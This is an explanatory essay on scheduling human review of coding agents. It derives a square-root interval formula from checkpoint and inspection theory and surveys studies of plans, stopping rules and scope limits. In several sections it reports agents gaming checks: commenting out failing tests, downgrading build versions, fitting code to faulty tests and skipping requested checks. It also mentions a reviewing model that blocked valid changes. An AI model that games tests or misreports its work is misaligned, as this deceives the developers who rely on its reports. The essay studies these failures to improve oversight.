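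Suppose a run changes 800 lines and leaves two mistakes in every 200. A developer who reviews after each 200 lines and finds 60% of the mistakes catches 4.8 of the eight on average. If the developer instead reads everything at the end, the share found might fall evenly from 60% in the first 200 lines to 35% in the last, for an average of 3.8 caught. Reviewing only at the end then misses 4.2 mistakes instead of 3.2, about a third more.

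This example probably overstates the difference in detection, because Fregnan and colleagues found the drop for only one of two types of mistake and the example applies it to every mistake. But the example also leaves out any work the agent builds on a mistake before a late review.

Practitioners suggest other reasons why long runs may be hard to review. Agarwal and colleagues drew on 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agents affect code review. In these accounts, reviewers start to skim when they have too much to read, and they are less careful with code that looks polished. They also struggle to judge code when nobody can explain why it was written that way. The theory is based on practitioners' beliefs and hasn't been tested, although the experiments on file position and complexity are consistent with it.

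Very frequent review has drawbacks too. Each review interrupts somebody, and reviewing small changes separately can miss errors that appear only when the parts work together. Approval rates rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, which could make frequent reviews less useful. A developer who has to approve twelve small changes in an afternoon may barely read the last few.

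Agents produce code at very different speeds, so a time limit alone won't keep reviews manageable. An agent might write 800 lines in ten minutes, or spend an hour investigating a bug and change only three lines. It makes sense to limit how much code an agent can produce before review as well as how long it can work.

### The argument for ending most human review

*The End of Code Review* (June 2026) argues that most human code review is no longer worthwhile. Its author, Martin Monperrus, thinks agents can find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. He argues that requiring people to review agents' code gives a false sense of safety, because they can't reliably spot subtle errors in plausible code and end up approving it when the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents write faster. The number of errors that only a person would catch keeps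 shrinking, but a person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review routine changes and bringing in people when that agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

The paper has no new data. Its evidence includes the rise in agents' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, studies that found automated review comments comparable to those of trained people, and the Microsoft research showing that reviewers rarely find deep bugs. But fixing a problem is a different task from judging somebody else's change, and METR's work with maintainers shows that code with a passing score isn't always acceptable. The Microsoft research also supports the case for human review, because although reviewers may be poor at finding bugs, they did ask about intent, which is where an agent's knowledge is most likely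 to fall short.

Yang and colleagues provide stronger support. In open-source projects, the best reviewing agent they tested found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is impressive because the original checks had missed those bugs. Newer models may do better, since the best overall score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. Still, the agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and Yang and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved.

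### Missing context, accountability and understanding

The main objection to letting agents review code is that they may not know what the code is supposed to do. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug per function, each breaking a rule of a particular field, such as calculating part of an insurance premium with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how easily it could infer the rule from the code.

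Those experiments used only five functions each, and a human reviewer who didn't know the rule would miss the bug too. They are therefore better evidence for giving the reviewer the right information than for having a person read every line. For the like button, the product manager could prevent the mistake by writing "one like per person" in the request, but somebody first has to notice that the rule is missing.

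Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writing of four early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed developers in 2026. Agents had taken on much more of the work, but people remained accountable for it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause their review of an AI's pull request, about twice the share who chose it for a human's. Monperrus agrees that some regulated code needs a named person who bears legal responsibility. But accountability improves the code only if it makes the accountable person review it more carefully, as some practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues say it does.

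People who stop reading code may also lose the ability to correct it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They focus mainly on AI companies, where agents already write most of the code, and quote an OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Those experiments tested learning, so they don't show how quickly an experienced team would lose its understanding if it stopped reviewing.

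Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations and keep documentation up to date, although he accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation. An explanation helps only if somebody reads and understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking this with comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that part would stop until they could. A software team could try a smaller version by picking one merged change each week and asking its owner to explain how it works and what would break without it.

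## Calculating how long an agent should run between reviews

People who ran large computers faced a similar choice long before coding agents existed. A long computation could fail, so operators saved its state from time to time and restarted from the last save. Saving more often used more computer time but left less work to repeat after a failure. Young observed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) that operators were following rules of thumb with little justification, and derived a better rule.

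### Saving computations and inspecting machines

Young's rule for the time between saves is:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

A computer Young was familiar with took 15 seconds to save its work and failed every 14.72 hours on average. For that computer, the rule gives an interval of 21 minutes between saves.

*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) explains the factor of 2. If failures are rare, they occur halfway through an interval on average, so each one destroys an average of half an interval of work. Daly's more exact calculation also showed that the time needed to restart the computer doesn't affect the best interval. The two minutes a developer spends explaining a mistake to an agent don't affect it either, because the explanation takes just as long whenever it happens.

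Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once. A crash is hard to miss, but a like counter that counts every click can look fine for weeks. Inspection theory deals with machines, such as backup generators, whose failures stay hidden until somebody checks. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe a trade-off between the cost of frequent inspections and the cost of leaving a machine broken for longer, and call the solution by Barlow and colleagues the most famous. With regular inspections, a failure stays hidden for about half the interval on average, according to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out the best schedule when inspectors can miss a failure.

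An agent's errors are more like hidden machine failures than crashes. Unlike a generator's failure, however, they also spread into later work, so a formula for agents needs a term for the effort of correcting that work.

### Deriving the formula

The simplest version uses five quantities:

- T is the number of hours the agent works between reviews.
- c is the fixed number of minutes each review takes, such as the time to recall the task and to get back into other work afterwards.
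- L is the number of serious errors per hour of agent work that only a review will reveal.
- w is the number of minutes added to a correction for every hour the agent builds on the error.
- q is the chance that a review catches an error that is there to find.

The time spent reading the code isn't part of c. If the developer reads each line once, the total reading time doesn't depend on the number of reviews.

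Reviewing every T hours costs c/T minutes per agent-hour in fixed time. Errors enter at random moments, so the next review comes T/2 hours later on average. If that review misses the error, the agent builds on it for another T hours, and so on. It takes 1/q reviews on average to catch an error, so 1/q − 1 of them miss it. The average time the agent spends building on an error is:

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

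Each of those hours adds w minutes to the correction, and there are L errors per agent-hour. The developer's total cost, in minutes per agent-hour, is therefore:

cost = c/T + L·w·T·(1/q − 1/2)

A longer T reduces the first part and increases the second. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + L·w·(1/q − 1/2) = 0

Solving for T gives:

best T = √(c / (L·w·(1/q − 1/2)))

If reviews catch every error, q is 1 and the best T is √(2c/(L·w)). This is Young's rule again, with 1/L as the average time between errors and c/w in place of the time to save a checkpoint.

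### A worked example

Suppose each review takes a fixed 15 minutes, the agent makes one serious error every ten hours (L = 0.1), and each hour of work built on an error adds 30 minutes to the correction. These values are illustrative.

If reviews catch every error, the best T is √(15/(0.1 × 30 × 0.5)), or about 3.2 hours. If they catch half, it is about 1.8 hours. The developer spends 9.5 minutes per agent-hour in the first case and 16.4 in the second, plus reading time. Less reliable reviews should be more frequent because a missed error remains until at least the next review.

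Here is the best T for other error rates:

| Errors per agent-hour | Reviews catch everything | Reviews catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6.3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 0.1 | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 0.4 | 1.6 hours | 0.9 hours |

Under Ord's constant-rate model, an agent with a ten-hour time horizon that works at five times human speed makes about 0.35 errors per hour. With the same c and w, it should run for 1.7 hours between reviews if reviews catch every error, and about one hour if they catch half.

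Better tests can lengthen these intervals. L includes only the errors that stay hidden until a review, so if tests exposed half of them promptly, L would halve and the best T would grow by 41%. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers the case in which a failure is hidden at first but eventually becomes apparent if no inspector has found it.

In practice, the review schedule also depends on when the run ends and when the developer sleeps. Suppose an agent runs for eight hours overnight with an error rate of 0.1 and perfect reviews. With a single review in the morning, the expected total time is 111 minutes, of which 15 go to the review and 96 to corrections. Three evenly spaced reviews would reduce the total to 77 minutes, but few developers would think it worth getting up twice in the night to save 34 minutes.

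### How accurate the inputs need to be

If a team's interval between reviews is x times the best length, its cost is (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. An interval twice or half the best length raises the cost by 25%, and one four times the best length more than doubles it.

The square root also reduces the effect of estimation errors on the interval. If a team thinks its agent makes one serious error every ten hours but the true figure is one every forty, it will review twice as often as it should, and its total overhead from reviews and errors will be 25% higher than necessary. A team that knows each input only roughly can still choose a reasonable interval, unless its estimation errors all push the interval in the same direction.

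For the same reason, a fourfold fall in the error rate only doubles the best T, so runs should lengthen gradually as agents improve. The time horizons METR measures have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If error rates per agent-hour halved at that pace and nothing else changed, the best T would double about every seven months.

The formula becomes less accurate when the agent typically makes several errors between reviews. Daly found the same problem with Young's rule, but using the rule still kept total running time within about 4% of the minimum, as long as a save took less than roughly half the average time between failures.

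### If correction costs grow faster or slower

The formula assumes that an error takes twice as much extra work to correct after two hours as after one. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives an explicit solution for losses that grow in proportion to the delay, but nobody has shown that corrections to agents' work follow this pattern.

Suppose instead that the extra time grows with the square of the delay, because each new feature depends on several faulty ones. If it is v minutes after one hour, it is 4v after two. With perfect reviews, the average squared delay is T²/3, so the cost is:

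cost = c/T + L·v·T²/3

Setting the slope to zero gives a cube root:

best T = ∛(3c / (2·L·v))

The growth could also be slower, like the square-root rise that Derek Jones found in one human project. The table compares the three patterns, assuming that a one-hour delay adds 30 minutes in all three.

| Growth in correction time | Added after 1 hour | Added after 4 hours | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|
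| Square root of the delay | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 6.1 hours |
| In proportion to the delay | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Square of the delay | 30 minutes | 480 minutes | 2.0 hours |

The calculated run lengths differ by a factor of three, although the correction needed after four hours differs by a factor of eight. If delay did not increase the correction needed, as the records of Menzies and colleagues suggest for many coding errors, there would be no reason to stop the agent before it finished.

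Under the square pattern, reviewing too often is also safer than reviewing too rarely. Doubling the best interval raises the cost by 67%, while halving it raises the cost by 42%. A team that suspects its agent's errors spread quickly should choose the shorter of two plausible intervals.

### If reviewers miss more in longer reviews

A fixed q is probably too generous to long runs, since reviewers seem to find fewer errors when they have more code to read. Suppose that q falls from 80% after one hour of agent work to 67% after two and 50% after four. This matches q = 1/(1 + T/4), and with the inputs from the worked example the cost becomes:

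cost = 15/T + 1.5T + 0.75T²

The best T is about 1.9 hours, and reviews of runs that long catch 68% of errors. A team that measured the 68% and treated it as fixed would get 2.3 hours from the original formula, because it would ignore that shorter runs are easier to check.

Very short intervals could lower q too, if reviewers become careless after many small approvals, as Yu and colleagues suspect.

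### One reviewer, several agents

Under the model, the best T minimises the developer's minutes per agent-hour, so it also maximises the number of agents one developer can supervise. If a developer supervising several agents is already overloaded at that interval, reviewing each agent less often makes the overload worse.

Suppose reading takes ten minutes per agent-hour. With perfect reviews every 3.2 hours, each agent needs 19.5 minutes of the developer's time per hour, so a developer who does nothing else can supervise three. If the developer doubles the interval, the time spent on corrections rises by more than the time spent on reviews falls. Each agent then needs about 22 minutes per hour, so the developer can supervise only two.

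Reviewing the agents together helps more. Suppose ten of the 15 fixed minutes come from breaking off other work and five from recalling what a particular agent was doing. A developer who reviews three agents in one sitting spends the ten minutes only once, so the fixed time falls to 8.3 minutes per agent. The best interval drops to 2.4 hours, and the time each agent needs falls too.

Agents also have to wait when the reviewer is busy. In a standard queueing model, where reviews arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is as long as an average review when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, and nine times as long at 90%. An agent can stop while it waits, which loses working time, or carry on, which adds to any hidden error. In the worked example, carrying on loses three minutes per agent-hour for each hour of waiting.

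A constant wait of this kind increases the loss without changing the best T. Similarly, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's rule holds approximately for computers even when errors are detected late, as long as the delay is short compared with the time between errors.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, though the agents need answers to questions rather than code reviews. It recommends one central system that counts the attention each question would take against asking it. Agents then search harder for an answer themselves when the person is busy. The advantage over a policy that ignores the queue of questions grows with the number of tasks. The model assumes that agents never act on a guess, but real coding agents often do.

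A simpler remedy is to limit the number of reviews per person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such a limit, set separately for each level of risk. When reviews exceed the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

### Damage that a review can't undo

Some errors do all their harm immediately. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per hour of deleting data that would take 200 hours to replace. The expected loss is 12 minutes per agent-hour, more than the 9.5 minutes that all the reviews and corrections take in the worked example. But the loss is the same whether the developer reviews every hour or every ten hours, so it doesn't affect the calculation of T.

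A scheduled review can't help with an irreversible error unless it happens to come before the damage. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, if an action becomes irreversible when the team deploys the software, a checkpoint after deployment can only document the result. The team has to check such an action before the agent takes it, even if the team reviewed the code recently.

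The formula does account for harm that continues until somebody notices. If a faulty counter on a live site loses usable data every hour, w should include the value of an hour's data, which shortens the interval.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual formula for a related quantity, the share of an agent's actions that a person should check. If unreviewed errors don't spread, it's best to check every action when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of checking it, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, checking only some actions can be best. In one example, the expected harm is roughly a third of the checking cost, and the formula gives 22% as the share to check. The formula's inputs are also assumptions, and it treats every action as equally risky, so it can't identify which actions to check.

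### Models built for AI agents

Several recent papers have applied similar reasoning to AI agents. The closest match to the square-root rule comes from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. They consider an agent that works in steps, has its work checked every k steps, and goes back to the last approved point if the check fails. When errors are rare, the best k is roughly:

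k = √(cost of a check / chance of an error per step)

This root has no 2 under it because a failed check discards the whole stretch of work, including the good part before the error. A developer who throws away a faulty run and starts again also loses that good part. If rebuilding takes 30 minutes for each hour discarded, the best T in the worked example falls from 3.2 to 2.2 hours.

Zhao and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where it made an error in about 5% of steps. When a check cost 1, 4 or 16 times as much as a step, the intervals with the lowest total cost, among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. The interval doubled each time the cost of a check quadrupled, as expected if it grows with the square root of that cost. They also showed that if a check has no fixed cost, only a cost for each step it covers, the agent's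 work should be checked after every step. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but the checker was a program that never made mistakes, and arithmetic steps are much more uniform than software work.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that works backwards from the end of a task to find the check times that minimise its expected duration. In a study, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with checks at the recommended times, a reduction of 13.5%.

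The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it was late. With real people, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule only with a single check at the end. They tested other schedules only in simulations. The experiment therefore supports checking during a task but doesn't show that their intervals were the best. The tasks also lasted minutes, and the agents made errors in 7–12.5% of steps.

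### Should the intervals be equal?

If errors arrive at a constant rate and each review covers only new work, equal intervals are best. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) instead assumes that a reviewer looks at the whole draft every time, so later reviews take longer. With a fixed number of reviews, the intervals should then stay the same or grow as the work proceeds. If reviewing takes almost no time, they should be nearly equal.

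The test used ten web pages, each built in ten steps with three reviews. The same AI model played the reviewer and, in separate sessions, scored the results out of 10.

| Reviews after steps | Average quality score |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 7.74 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6.58 |
| No reviews | 4.36 |

Reviewing only near the end was clearly worse, but the difference between the top two schedules was within the margin of error. The early schedule helped mainly by giving the reviewer less to look at. That advantage disappears if a developer can reliably see what has changed since the last review and read only that.

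A team may also want to review early because the formula assumes that errors enter at random, whereas an agent often misreads a request in the first few minutes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and the first review would come after 3.2 hours. If the agent has misread the request, an extra review after 12 minutes would catch the mistake three hours sooner and save 90 minutes of correction. The average saving is 18 minutes per run, which barely justifies a full 15-minute review but easily justifies a five-minute look at the agent's plan.

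*The Critical Horizon* (2026) favours equal spacing for a different purpose, tracing where a fault entered after the run. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, equal spacing had a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.77 when the checkpoints were all early or all late. This matters more to a team that struggles to trace errors than to one that mainly wants to stop them spreading.

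### When one interval doesn't suit every run

An average error rate can hide large differences between runs. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI monitor advise a coding agent at fixed intervals on 300 software problems. Of the 155 problems the agent had failed without help, it solved 23.9% with advice every three steps and 14.2% with advice every 15 steps. Of the other 145, it solved at least 88% at every interval tested, so the frequent checks mostly wasted computing.

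Nobody knows beforehand which kind of run they have, but the first few checks provide some evidence. Wang and colleagues built a system that lengthens the interval after each check that finds nothing serious and resets it after one that finds the agent stuck or making things worse. The agent solved 76 more of the 300 problems with this system than without a monitor, though some of the gain may have come from the quality of the monitor's advice rather than its timing. A developer could follow the same rule with human reviews, but nobody has tested that.

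The formula also doesn't account for the harm that more checks can do. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) used an automated checker to choose between a coding agent's possible next steps. The agent solved 72.3% of problems when the checker acted on fewer than one step in 200, and 67.2% when it acted on every step. The checker sometimes chose the worse option, so using it on every step introduced errors. A human reviewer who asks for unnecessary changes could have a similar effect.

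Checks triggered by events may work better than checks at fixed intervals. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared the two for agents that operate ordinary software. Fixed-interval checks always cost more. They were about as accurate on long tasks but notably less accurate on tasks of around ten steps, because they often came too early or too late. For coding agents, the calculated T may therefore work best as an upper limit, with the review held earlier if the agent reaches a natural stopping point.

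### Estimating the inputs

Researchers haven't measured any of the four inputs well for human review of coding agents. The least well measured is probably w. The like-button example implies that each hour of delay adds about 20 minutes to the developer's correction, but its figures are invented.

Teams can estimate q by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends. They can't rely on reviewers' impressions instead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

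L changes whenever the agent does, so an old estimate can be wrong. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, tracked an AI job interviewer through 2,611 rated interviews. Its reliability shifted even between the company's recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current performance was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update. The five-week figure is imprecise and comes from a different kind of agent, but a team that gets a new model every few weeks probably shouldn't trust last quarter's error rate.

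A team can also adjust its interval without estimating L, w or q separately. At the best T, the two parts of the cost are equal, so the fixed time spent on reviews should match the extra correction time caused by delay. If they differ, the team can calculate a new interval:

new T = old T × √(fixed review time / extra correction time)

Suppose an agent works 200 hours in a month with a review every four hours. The 50 reviews take 750 minutes of fixed time, and the developers estimate that late discovery added 3,000 minutes to their corrections. The ratio of fixed time to added correction time is one quarter. Its square root is one half, so the developers should try halving the interval to two hours.

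The developers have to estimate how long each correction would have taken if they had caught the error at once, and count only the time beyond that. They should also include errors found after the final review. Otherwise, a team whose reviewers miss many errors will record few corrections, and the calculation will yield a longer interval between reviews when the team should be reviewing more often.

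## Fixed stopping points: plans, budgets, failed checks and merges

A team can choose most of a run's natural stopping points in advance. The earliest comes before the agent has changed any code.

### Approving the plan

OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have a plan mode like Claude Code's. The developer can accept the agent's plan or send it back with comments.

Developers often accept plans without reading them properly. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, and six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply accepted them. One read at most a page before accepting, and later lost 30 minutes during a deployment because of a section they had skipped.

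The researchers then built Waypoint, an editor extension that makes the agent write a plan for review. The plan lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, the alternatives it rejected, what it will leave out, and pass-or-fail criteria for each phase. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion.

Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. One feature let users restore deleted bookmarks, and the other let them reorder and pin bookmarks in a list. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help, and also built the features 16 times with no plan.

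| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to build the feature | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of building it | $3.29 | $4.15 |

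The fourth row counts requests that developers made during review, that the accepted plan included, and that the researchers could check afterwards. Of the seven that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode, six concerned planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The agents mostly built what developers had added but skipped the checks.

The benefit to the finished software is less clear. All 48 versions, including the 16 built without a plan, passed every test the researchers had written for the two features. The requests were already clear, and the tests didn't cover the interface. One version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Waypoint also gives the agent extra instructions while it builds, so the study can't separate the effect of a better review from that of telling the agent to record evidence.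 Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they scored no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

The value of the extra ten minutes depends on how often the agent misreads requests. In the earlier example, where it misread one request in five, an early check saved 18 minutes on average. An ordinary plan review takes less than half that time, while a Waypoint review would use up the whole saving. Several of the developers preferred to use Waypoint for large or risky changes and something quicker for a small bug.

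A plan can also come too early to include important facts. One practitioner described a plan that relied on an impossible connection because the rule against it was deep in another team's documentation. The agent had no way to know about the rule, and a reviewer who didn't know about it either would have approved the plan.

There is better evidence that a plan helps the agent itself. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent with four models on 497 software problems, with and without a standard plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, though the drop was small for two of them. Removing a single step could do more harm than removing the whole plan. Part of that harm came from DeepSeek-R1, which started producing malformed tool calls when the plan changed,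 so that part may not apply to other models.

Each model also solved 11 to 34 problems only when it had no plan. Much of this was chance, but in the cases the researchers examined, the model following the plan had written a faulty test and then kept changing the code to pass it. The plans were the same for every problem, and no person had approved them. The experiment therefore supports giving an agent a sensible procedure, but it didn't test stopping for approval.

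### Limits on time, spending and size

The harness can end a run when it reaches a limit on minutes, money, tokens, turns or changed lines. The developer then receives unfinished work, so the harness should save the code and the agent should report what remains. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) labels runs that hit a limit separately from those in which the agent declares the task complete or asks for help. Teams could do the same in their records, because an agent that ran out of turns may have been close to finishing.

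Tight limits can stop an agent before it finishes useful work. The second part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that the company originally gave its agent ten turns per session and three retries. This was enough to change a setting or a single line of code. But when changing one file meant updating all the code that used it, the agent often ran out of turns.

A limit on changed lines controls the reviewer's workload more directly than a time limit does, but line count is a rough measure of reviewing effort. Renaming a function can change a thousand lines that a reviewer can check in a few minutes, while three new lines in a database query might take an hour to check.

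With loose limits, an agent may keep working after its code is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code after every step and later ran a benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In successful runs, a median of 54% of Claude Haiku 5.5's steps came after the first correct version, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents spent most of those steps running tests and rereading code. Across the models and benchmarks, agents submitted a broken version in 1–8% of the runs that had reached a correct one.

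An agent can't see the hidden tests, so it can't stop at the first correct version, but it can stop when its own tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs to work out what would have happened if the agent had stopped as soon as tests passed twice on the same code. In 386 new runs, this rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of problems solved by one percentage point, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points.

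Yang and colleagues also show where the loss comes from:

loss = share of runs the rule stops × share of those in which the agent would have changed the code later × net share of those changes that would have repaired it

Suppose the rule stops half of all runs, and the agent would have changed its code in 40% of the stopped runs. Suppose also that those changes would have repaired the code ten percentage points more often than they broke it. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or two percentage points. If the agent would have changed its code in only 10% of the stopped runs, the loss is half a point. A team can measure the first two shares from its own logs. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke the code more often than they repaired it, so stopping early improved the results.

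Both studies used bug fixes in well-tested projects. When an agent builds a feature with several parts, its tests may pass when only the first part is built, as in the unfinished bookmark feature. The rule is safer if the agent must also meet every criterion in the plan before it stops.

### Repeated failures

An agent that keeps failing the same test may be stuck. The second part of *Minions* describes how the payments company Stripe limits retries. When an agent submits a change, Stripe runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million and applies any automatic repairs. The agent gets one chance to fix the remaining failures. If the second test run also fails, the work goes to a person.

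Stripe says it limits rounds because test runs take time and money and extra rounds bring diminishing returns. It doesn't publish figures for other limits, so a team with cheap, fast tests might reasonably allow more rounds.

A simple count of failures can stop a run for the wrong reason. *Knowing When to Stop* recommends different responses to different causes. If a command fails once because of a temporary fault, the agent should retry it. If the agent lacks permission to write files, it should report that it needs help, because retrying won't work. If the testing software is damaged, the agent should save its work and state what it couldn't check.

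The test may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. An agent with a different but valid solution would fail every time. The reviewer should therefore read the failing test before asking for more code changes.

Agents can also avoid the limit by making a faulty test pass. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. It found that the models fitted their code to the test in 1.7% to 21.7% of attempts, depending on the model, and that a run of earlier failures was not a warning sign of this behavior.

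### Files outside the agreed scope

The harness can compare the files an agent changes with a list agreed beforehand, then block the edit or end the run if a file isn't on the list. This is most useful for files that determine whether the work passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how agents can pass checks without fixing the software, for example by changing tests, expected outputs, time limits, build settings or dependency versions.

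Early versions of Spotify's agent commented out failing tests and switched projects to older versions of Java to make them build, two of the company's engineers said in a talk (InfoQ, *QCon London 2026*, 2026). An agent that turns off the double-click test for the like button can then report that every test passes.

A scope limit can also be too narrow. Spotify's first agent could see only the files its user had selected. It lacked the information it needed if the user chose too few, and had more text than the model could handle if they chose too many. Letting the agent read the whole project but restricting what it can change avoids the problem of missing information. The agent also needs permission to add tests, because a new feature should have some.

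The number of changed files can also reveal a design problem. In the Waypoint study, one developer had the agent agree to create a shared module instead of editing 83 places in the code separately. The agent created the module but connected only one of those places to it, then made separate edits across 34 files. All the tests passed, but a limit on unplanned files would have alerted the developer while the agent was still working.

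### Departures from the plan

Agents don't follow plans reliably, and Liu and colleagues found that agents followed them less closely on a harder benchmark. Repeating the plan every five steps improved results for all four models, and it's easy to try before adding more stops.

Some departures from the plan are sensible, so it would be a mistake to stop the agent at every one. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when a problem was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. A developer usually cares more about whether each person is limited to one like than about whether the agent wrote the test before or after the code. It makes sense to let the agent change its method if it records the reason, and to stop it if it drops or alters something the developer asked for.

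Pass-or-fail criteria make such omissions easier to find. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 criteria. Agents marked 161 as complete, with evidence such as test results, and left the other 49 for people because they concerned things like visual layout. But the agents wrote these records themselves, so a separate check should repeat the tests instead of relying on their reports.

### Checks that keep a run going

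Automatic checks let an agent work longer between reviews because they report many errors directly to the agent, so fewer stay hidden until a person reviews the work.

Type checkers and reviewing agents are useful checks alongside tests. A type checker examines a program without running it, to see whether its parts exchange the right kinds of data. It would report an error if the agent passed a post to a function that expects a user account. A reviewing agent compares the finished change with the original request, and might notice that the first agent had added a weekly email nobody asked for.

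The order of checks matters when an agent has few attempts to pass them. Stripe runs quick style checks before the full tests, so an agent is less likely to waste one of its two attempts on a formatting error.

### How Spotify supervises its agents

Spotify uses agents mainly for maintenance, such as moving hundreds of programs to a new version of a shared component. It already had a system that made simple changes with scripts, and in 2025 it replaced some of the scripts with an agent but kept the process for reviewing and merging changes. By November, its teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025).

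The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the agent produces nothing, somebody may have to make the change by hand, which is a minor annoyance. If it submits code that fails the tests, an engineer has to decide whether to repair it. Spotify worries most about code that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of changes.

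The company's checks deal with the second kind directly. The agent has a single "verify" tool, which selects the checks a project needs. For example, if it finds a settings file for Maven, a Java build system, it runs the Maven build and tests. It then sends the agent a short version of any error message. All the checks run again before the agent can open a pull request, and if one fails, the user gets an error message instead.

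To catch the third kind, Spotify added a reviewing model that compared each change with the original instructions. It rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected its work in half of those cases, so about one session in eight stayed rejected. Spotify hadn't formally evaluated the reviewing model, so nobody knows how many rejections were right.

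Some of the reviewing model's rejections were probably wrong. InfoQ reports that Spotify had removed it by March 2026 because it was too rigid and blocked valid changes. Spotify's engineers said that models had improved and that telling the agent to verify its work was now enough. That may not be true for a team with a weaker agent or fewer tests.

The checks were much less useful where there were no tests. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a project to move data pipelines to new datasets. Most of the programs had no tests for the agent to run, so the teams that owned them had to test the changes by hand before merging. Where a change needed human judgement, the agent left the code alone and added a comment linking to instructions. Spotify completed 240 changes this way.

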